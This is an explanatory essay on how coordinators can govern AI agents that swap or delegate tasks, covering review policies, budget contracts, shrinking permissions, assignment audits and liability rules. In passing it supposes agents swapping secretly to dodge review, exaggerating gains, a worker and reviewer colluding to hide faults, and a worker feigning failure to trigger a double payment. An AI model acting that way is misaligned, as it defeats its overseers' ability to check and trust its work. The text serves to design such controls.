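Whoever runs a group of AI agents can forbid them to change their assignments, allow only changes they register with the coordinator, or allow all changes. The table shows how each policy affects the system's total when agents A and B want to swap tasks X and Y. The swap saves the agents 4. In the harmful case, A is due to check X later, so the swap also removes an independent check worth 10.

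| Policy | Harmless swap | Harmful swap | Who has to know what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid | 0 | 0 | The coordinator must be able to tell who did each task |
| Allow if registered | +4 | 0 | The coordinator must see the proposal in time and know the harm |
| Allow freely | +4 | −6 | The agents would have to know the harm, and care about it, to avoid the loss |

A ban also relies heavily on the coordinator's original assignment, since nobody else may correct it.

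### When registration pays

The table leaves out the cost of reviewing proposals. If each review costs $k$ and a share $q$ of the proposed swaps are harmful, the average results per proposal are

$$\text{forbid: } 0, \qquad \text{register: } 4(1-q) - k, \qquad \text{allow freely: } 4(1-q) - 6q = 4 - 10q.$$

Registration beats free swapping if $k$ is below $6q$, and beats a ban if $k$ is below $4(1-q)$. A review is worth at most 0.6 when 10 percent of swaps are harmful, and its value peaks at 2.4 when 40 percent are. If a review costs more than 2.4, the coordinator should skip it and either forbid all swaps or allow all of them. For small tasks, a language model that reads every proposal could easily be too expensive, while a program that applies a fixed rule costs almost nothing.

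The coordinator also needs to learn of a swap before it happens, because it can't undo a leak afterwards. If it sees every proposal but doesn't know about the planned check, it will approve the harmful swap, so registration does no better than free swapping and adds $k$ in overhead.

Real coordinators will fall in between. Suppose a quarter of swaps are harmful, and the coordinator catches 80 percent of those but wrongly rejects 10 percent of the harmless ones. Registration then yields an average of 4 × 0.75 × 0.9 − 6 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 2.4 before review costs, compared with 1.5 for free swapping.

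The coordinator doesn't need to know the agents' costs if it can charge them for the harm they cause. For example, if a swap gains A and B 4 in total but causes harm of 10, they go ahead when there is no fee and drop the swap when the fee is 10. If the harm were 3, they would pay 3 and still gain 1. Agents that own nothing can't pay such a fee, so the coordinator itself has to compare the gain with the harm, and the agents have a reason to exaggerate the gain.

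Agents that expect a rejection may also swap without registering. To deter A and B, the penalty times the chance of detection must exceed their joint gain of 4. The penalty must be above 8 if the coordinator detects half of all secret swaps, and above 40 if it detects one in ten. Monitoring private channels, as Nakamura and colleagues did, would allow a smaller penalty.

Sometimes a fixed rule can replace the estimate of harm. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for managing the documents that AI agents rely on. In its governed mode, no author may approve its own version. The interface that changes a document's status enforces this, so a faulty or dishonest client program can't get around it. Under such a rule, A and B could swap, but A could no longer approve X. The coordinator would have to find another reviewer, and the system could keep both the saving and the check. The rule fails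 if B submits A's work under B's name, so it depends on an accurate record of who did what.

### Switches in current products

Some products control hand-overs by direction. *Transfer Control*, a guide to Google's Agent Development Kit, explains that a parent agent can always pass a conversation to its children. Developers can separately block transfers back to the parent and between siblings. Blocking only sibling transfers prevents direct swaps but still lets the parent delegate. A Google Cloud product for customer service has a more selective rule that blocks transfers to a particular agent whenever a stated condition is true. A developer could use it to keep X away from A if the condition can refer to the planned check. Anthropic leaves its agent teams off by default.

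Such switches control the official transfer tool, but they don't stop agent A from doing agent B's work and leaving the result in a file both can open.

### What a budget cap prevents

In late 2025, two agents in a four-agent research system spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, and their owners received a bill for \$47,000. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, use this case to argue for explicit limits on what an agent may consume. Their contract has seven parts:

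$$C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi).$$

The contract specifies the inputs $I$, the outputs $O$, the skills and tools $S$ that the agent may use, and the agent's resource limits $R$ and time limits $T$. It also specifies the success criteria $\Phi$ and the conditions $\Psi$ that end the contract whether or not the work is finished.

An agent that hands on work issues subcontracts, whose budgets together may not exceed its own:

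$$\sum_i R_i \le R_{\text{parent}}.$$

If a parent has 100,000 tokens and gives two workers 40,000 each, it can give a third at most 20,000. This limit applies at every level, so adding subcontractors can't increase the total.

Ye and Tan also let unused budget return to a shared pool, which starts with a reserve, typically 10 to 15 percent. The pool can replace a private loan between agents. In the earlier budget example, A's 4 spare units go back to the pool, and the coordinator can give B the 3 it needs to finish X. The coordinator also learns that it underestimated X. But B may have to wait until A finishes, and A gains nothing by saving.

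In one test, three agents researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics, with a combined limit of 100,000 tokens. The budgets handed out never added up to more than the limit, but this is weak evidence about how agents behave, because a program checked the sums when it issued the subcontracts. It is more informative that one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor gets the exact token count only after a call to a model ends, so it can refuse the next call but can't cut off the current one. A coordinator with a strict limit therefore has to keep some budget in reserve.

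Limits can also reduce quality. On 70 programming problems, agents with contracts used 90 percent fewer tokens than agents without them, but solved 52.9 percent of the problems rather than 60 percent. The difference in problems solved wasn't statistically significant, though an experiment of this size could miss a real loss. The agents with contracts were also limited to half as many rounds of revision, which accounts for some of the reduction in tokens.

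Agents can overspend even a correctly divided budget if the bookkeeping is faulty. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of overspending from 21 agent frameworks. One recurring fault occurs when several workers draw on a shared balance at once. Each finds enough left because the others' use hasn't yet been deducted, and together they spend too much. Khan reproduced this in 30 out of 30 runs. Locking the balance during each deduction prevented it in all 30, as did a type of budget object that a program can't copy. Agents that lend each other budget without updating a common record could similarly spend the same tokens twice.

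Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a subtler failure. A coordinator may make two payments and gives two workers the right to make one each:

1. One worker makes its payment.
2. The other sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator assumes that this worker has failed and takes back its unused right.
4. The worker that has already paid receives this right and pays again.
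5. The delayed payment then goes through, which makes three.

Zhu and Wang's solution treats an uncertain payment as spent until there is proof that it didn't happen. Some of the budget may stay frozen for a long time, but a worker can no longer get a payment for a colleague by pretending to have failed.

None of these safeguards prevents agents from swapping tasks within their caps. Suppose A and B may each spend 10, and a swap that gives A task X lowers their total spending while keeping both within their limits. If A is due to check X later, the swap is harmful because A would be checking its own work, but a coordinator that looks only at spending will mistake it for an improvement. Success criteria that test only the result don't help either, because A's work on X may pass every test.

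### Permissions that can only shrink

Tasks often come with access to files, tools or accounts, and controlling that access can stop some swaps that a budget can't. A common principle is that an agent may hand on no more authority than it has. *DelegateGuard* (2026) states this as a set of conditions on the parent's grant $G_p$ and the child's grant $G_c$. The child's purpose must be the same as the parent's or narrower, and its data, permitted operations and permitted destinations must all be subsets of the parent's. In addition,

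$$\text{depth}(G_c) < \text{depth}(G_p),$$

where depth limits how many more times agents can hand the work on. An agent at depth zero has to do the work itself.

For example, an orchestrator summarising a confidential contract may let another agent format the summary and send it to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the hand-over before the formatting agent receives anything.

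Comparing the child's permissions with the parent's may not be enough. In the example of the customer records, B can pass on its right to read them, since it holds that right, and A still has web access from its own task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) has a stricter rule, under which each agent's scope is the overlap between what it received and what its own role allows:

$$S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) \sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i).$$

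A's role doesn't include access to customer records, so A can't read them even if B hands over a task that requires them. The surrounding infrastructure calculates the overlap between what A's role allows and what the task allows, so neither agent can change it.

Other designs restrict who may hand work to whom. *AgentCap* (2026) requires an explicit rule for each pair of agent types, so an operator could stop agents with customer records from delegating to agents with web access by leaving out the rule for that pair. The delegating agent signs each hand-over, and a verifier checks the entire chain every time. Under *Mandato* (2026), no subcontractor can automatically perform an action that needs a human's confirmation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes hand-overs that take effect only if several parties approve, which would let a coordinator and a security officer each veto a swap.

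Permissions that can only shrink when a task is handed on suit subcontracts better than swaps. If agents A and B swap tasks X and Y, and the tasks need different tools, each agent has to gain access it didn't have, so a strict overlap rule blocks even a harmless swap. The coordinator can get around this by cancelling both grants and issuing new ones, but then the agents have to register the swap.

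A task's limits are also hard to express in a form that a program can check and a user can understand. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this problem unsettled, although several proposals call for both narrowing authority at each step and recording the chain of delegation. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) considers the underlying standards mature and asks whether they can work together to govern agents that nobody fully trusts.

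Records need to include the coordinator's conditions as well as the agents' names. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes how a binding requirement can weaken when one agent summarises its work for the next. If "A must not review X" becomes a suggestion in B's notes, even an honest agent may ignore it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a fixed format for every hand-over and a final check of the result against the user's original request. The format could have separate fields for the worker, the reviewer and any binding conditions.

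### Testing whether the right agent has the work

A complete record lets a coordinator look for better assignments itself. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced iCORE, which keeps three linked records: the agents' visible actions and results, the remaining work and who is responsible for it, and the evidence that connects the first two.

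iCORE uses these records to test what Zhang and colleagues call agent-assignment stability. For each piece of work $q$, the application specifies which agents $m$ could do it and gives each a value $v(m,q)$ between 0 and 1. The value can reflect success rates, speed, cost and risk. The assignment of $q$ to agent $\alpha(q)$ is stable if

$$\max_m \big[\,v(m,q) - v(\alpha(q),q)\,\big] \le \epsilon,$$

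so no feasible agent is better by more than a set margin $\epsilon$.

Let $s$ be the share of the work, weighted by importance, that passes this test. Regret is how much the total weighted value could rise under the best feasible reassignment. Moving a stable piece of work gains at most $\epsilon$, and moving any other piece gains at most 1, so

$$\text{regret} \le \epsilon s + (1 - s) = 1 - (1-\epsilon)\,s.$$

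With a margin of 0.05, regret is at most 0.05 if all the work is stable and at most 0.24 if 80 percent of it is.

The test can miss swaps because it checks each task separately. Dividing the costs of A and B by 10 and subtracting the results from 1 converts them into values. Under the mistaken assignment, B does X at a value of 0.1, while A could do it at 0.6. If A has room for both tasks, the test correctly flags X. But if each agent has room for only one task and the list of feasible agents leaves out busy ones, A isn't available for X and B isn't available for Y. Both assignments count as stable, although a swap would save 4. If the list includes busy agents, the test flags the mistake but also flags the corrected assignment, because A would do Y slightly better than B. To find swaps, a coordinator has to compare complete assignments.

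Zhang and colleagues assume agents that cooperate fully and don't act strategically. By stability they mean that a suitable agent has the work, as judged by the application's own values. Agents could still have a reason to make a side deal, depending on what they themselves would gain from it. For example, a worker and its reviewer could both be the best agents for their jobs and still agree to hide faults. The core and collusion-resistant payment rules address whether agents have such a reason.

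The test also depends on accurate information about ability. iCORE ignores agents' unsupported claims about themselves, but a record can be wrong too. In one experiment, the researchers shuffled the agents' declared abilities and left the real ones unchanged. The quality score barely changed, from 0.818 to 0.825, while performance on the required work fell from 1.000 to 0.833. An agent with a borrowed record, like W in the earlier example, could mislead the audit in the same way.

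Giving agents feedback from the audit helped in the main experiments. When a language model chose the actions, performance rose from 0.356 when the system only observed to 0.667 when it also diagnosed problems and proposed repairs. The model had only half a billion parameters and picked each action from a prepared list, so the benefit for current agents could be quite different.

### Renegotiation and responsibility

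*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a broader set of rules for agents that hire each other, including agents from different companies. It reports no experiments.

Contracts would let the parties renegotiate after unforeseen events and compensate a worker if the client cancels. A contract could also name a backup agent that takes over automatically if the worker misses a deadline. An agent that abandons a task might have to pay the difference if its replacement costs more. If it had agreed to do the task for 5 and the replacement costs 8, it would owe 3. This rule discourages agents from claiming tasks they don't intend to finish, but it also makes honest agents wary of tasks that may turn out bigger than expected.

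Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods and rising fees for frequent transfers to stop agents from passing a task back and forth. A fee of 1 would still leave A and B a gain of 3 from their swap, but it would prevent any swap worth less than 1.

An agent that subcontracts would pass on only the permissions its subcontractor needs. It might also need a separate permission to decide who receives them, because being able to do a task doesn't make an agent a good judge of other agents. An agent without that permission would have to ask an outside verifier. Models made poor choices in DecisionBench, which supports this precaution.

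Each agent would be responsible to whoever hired it, including for work it subcontracted. If a coordinator hired B and B hired A, B would check A's work and sign a report on it. The coordinator would check B's own work and whether B had checked A's properly. If A's work failed, the coordinator would hold B liable, and B could seek compensation from A.

Full liability could prevent the harmful swap even if the coordinator never hears about it. With the error rates given earlier, the swap raises the chance of an uncaught error in X from 8 to 18 percent. If B has to pay the 100 that such an error costs, the swap adds 10 to the pair's expected costs, which is more than the 4 they save.

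B doesn't need to have the full 100. Tomašev and colleagues propose that workers put down a deposit, which they lose if their work fails. A deposit above 40 is enough, because the swap raises B's chance of losing it by 10 percentage points, which outweighs the gain of 4. But even without a swap, B would lose a deposit of 40 in 8 percent of cases, so the coordinator has to pay B 3.2 more to take the job. Somebody also has to trace the error to X and decide fairly whether B forfeits the deposit.

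Other researchers have tested some of the components separately. Ye and Tan's trial shows that a program can enforce budget limits on subcontracts. In the experiments by Wyse and colleagues, automatic payments helped agents keep their agreements, while the reputation systems that Tewolde and colleagues tested did little to increase cooperation. These experiments didn't test liability along a chain of agents.

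Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long delegation chains. These are points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority. An agent without money can't credibly accept liability, so it would have to stop and ask unless its owner covers the losses.
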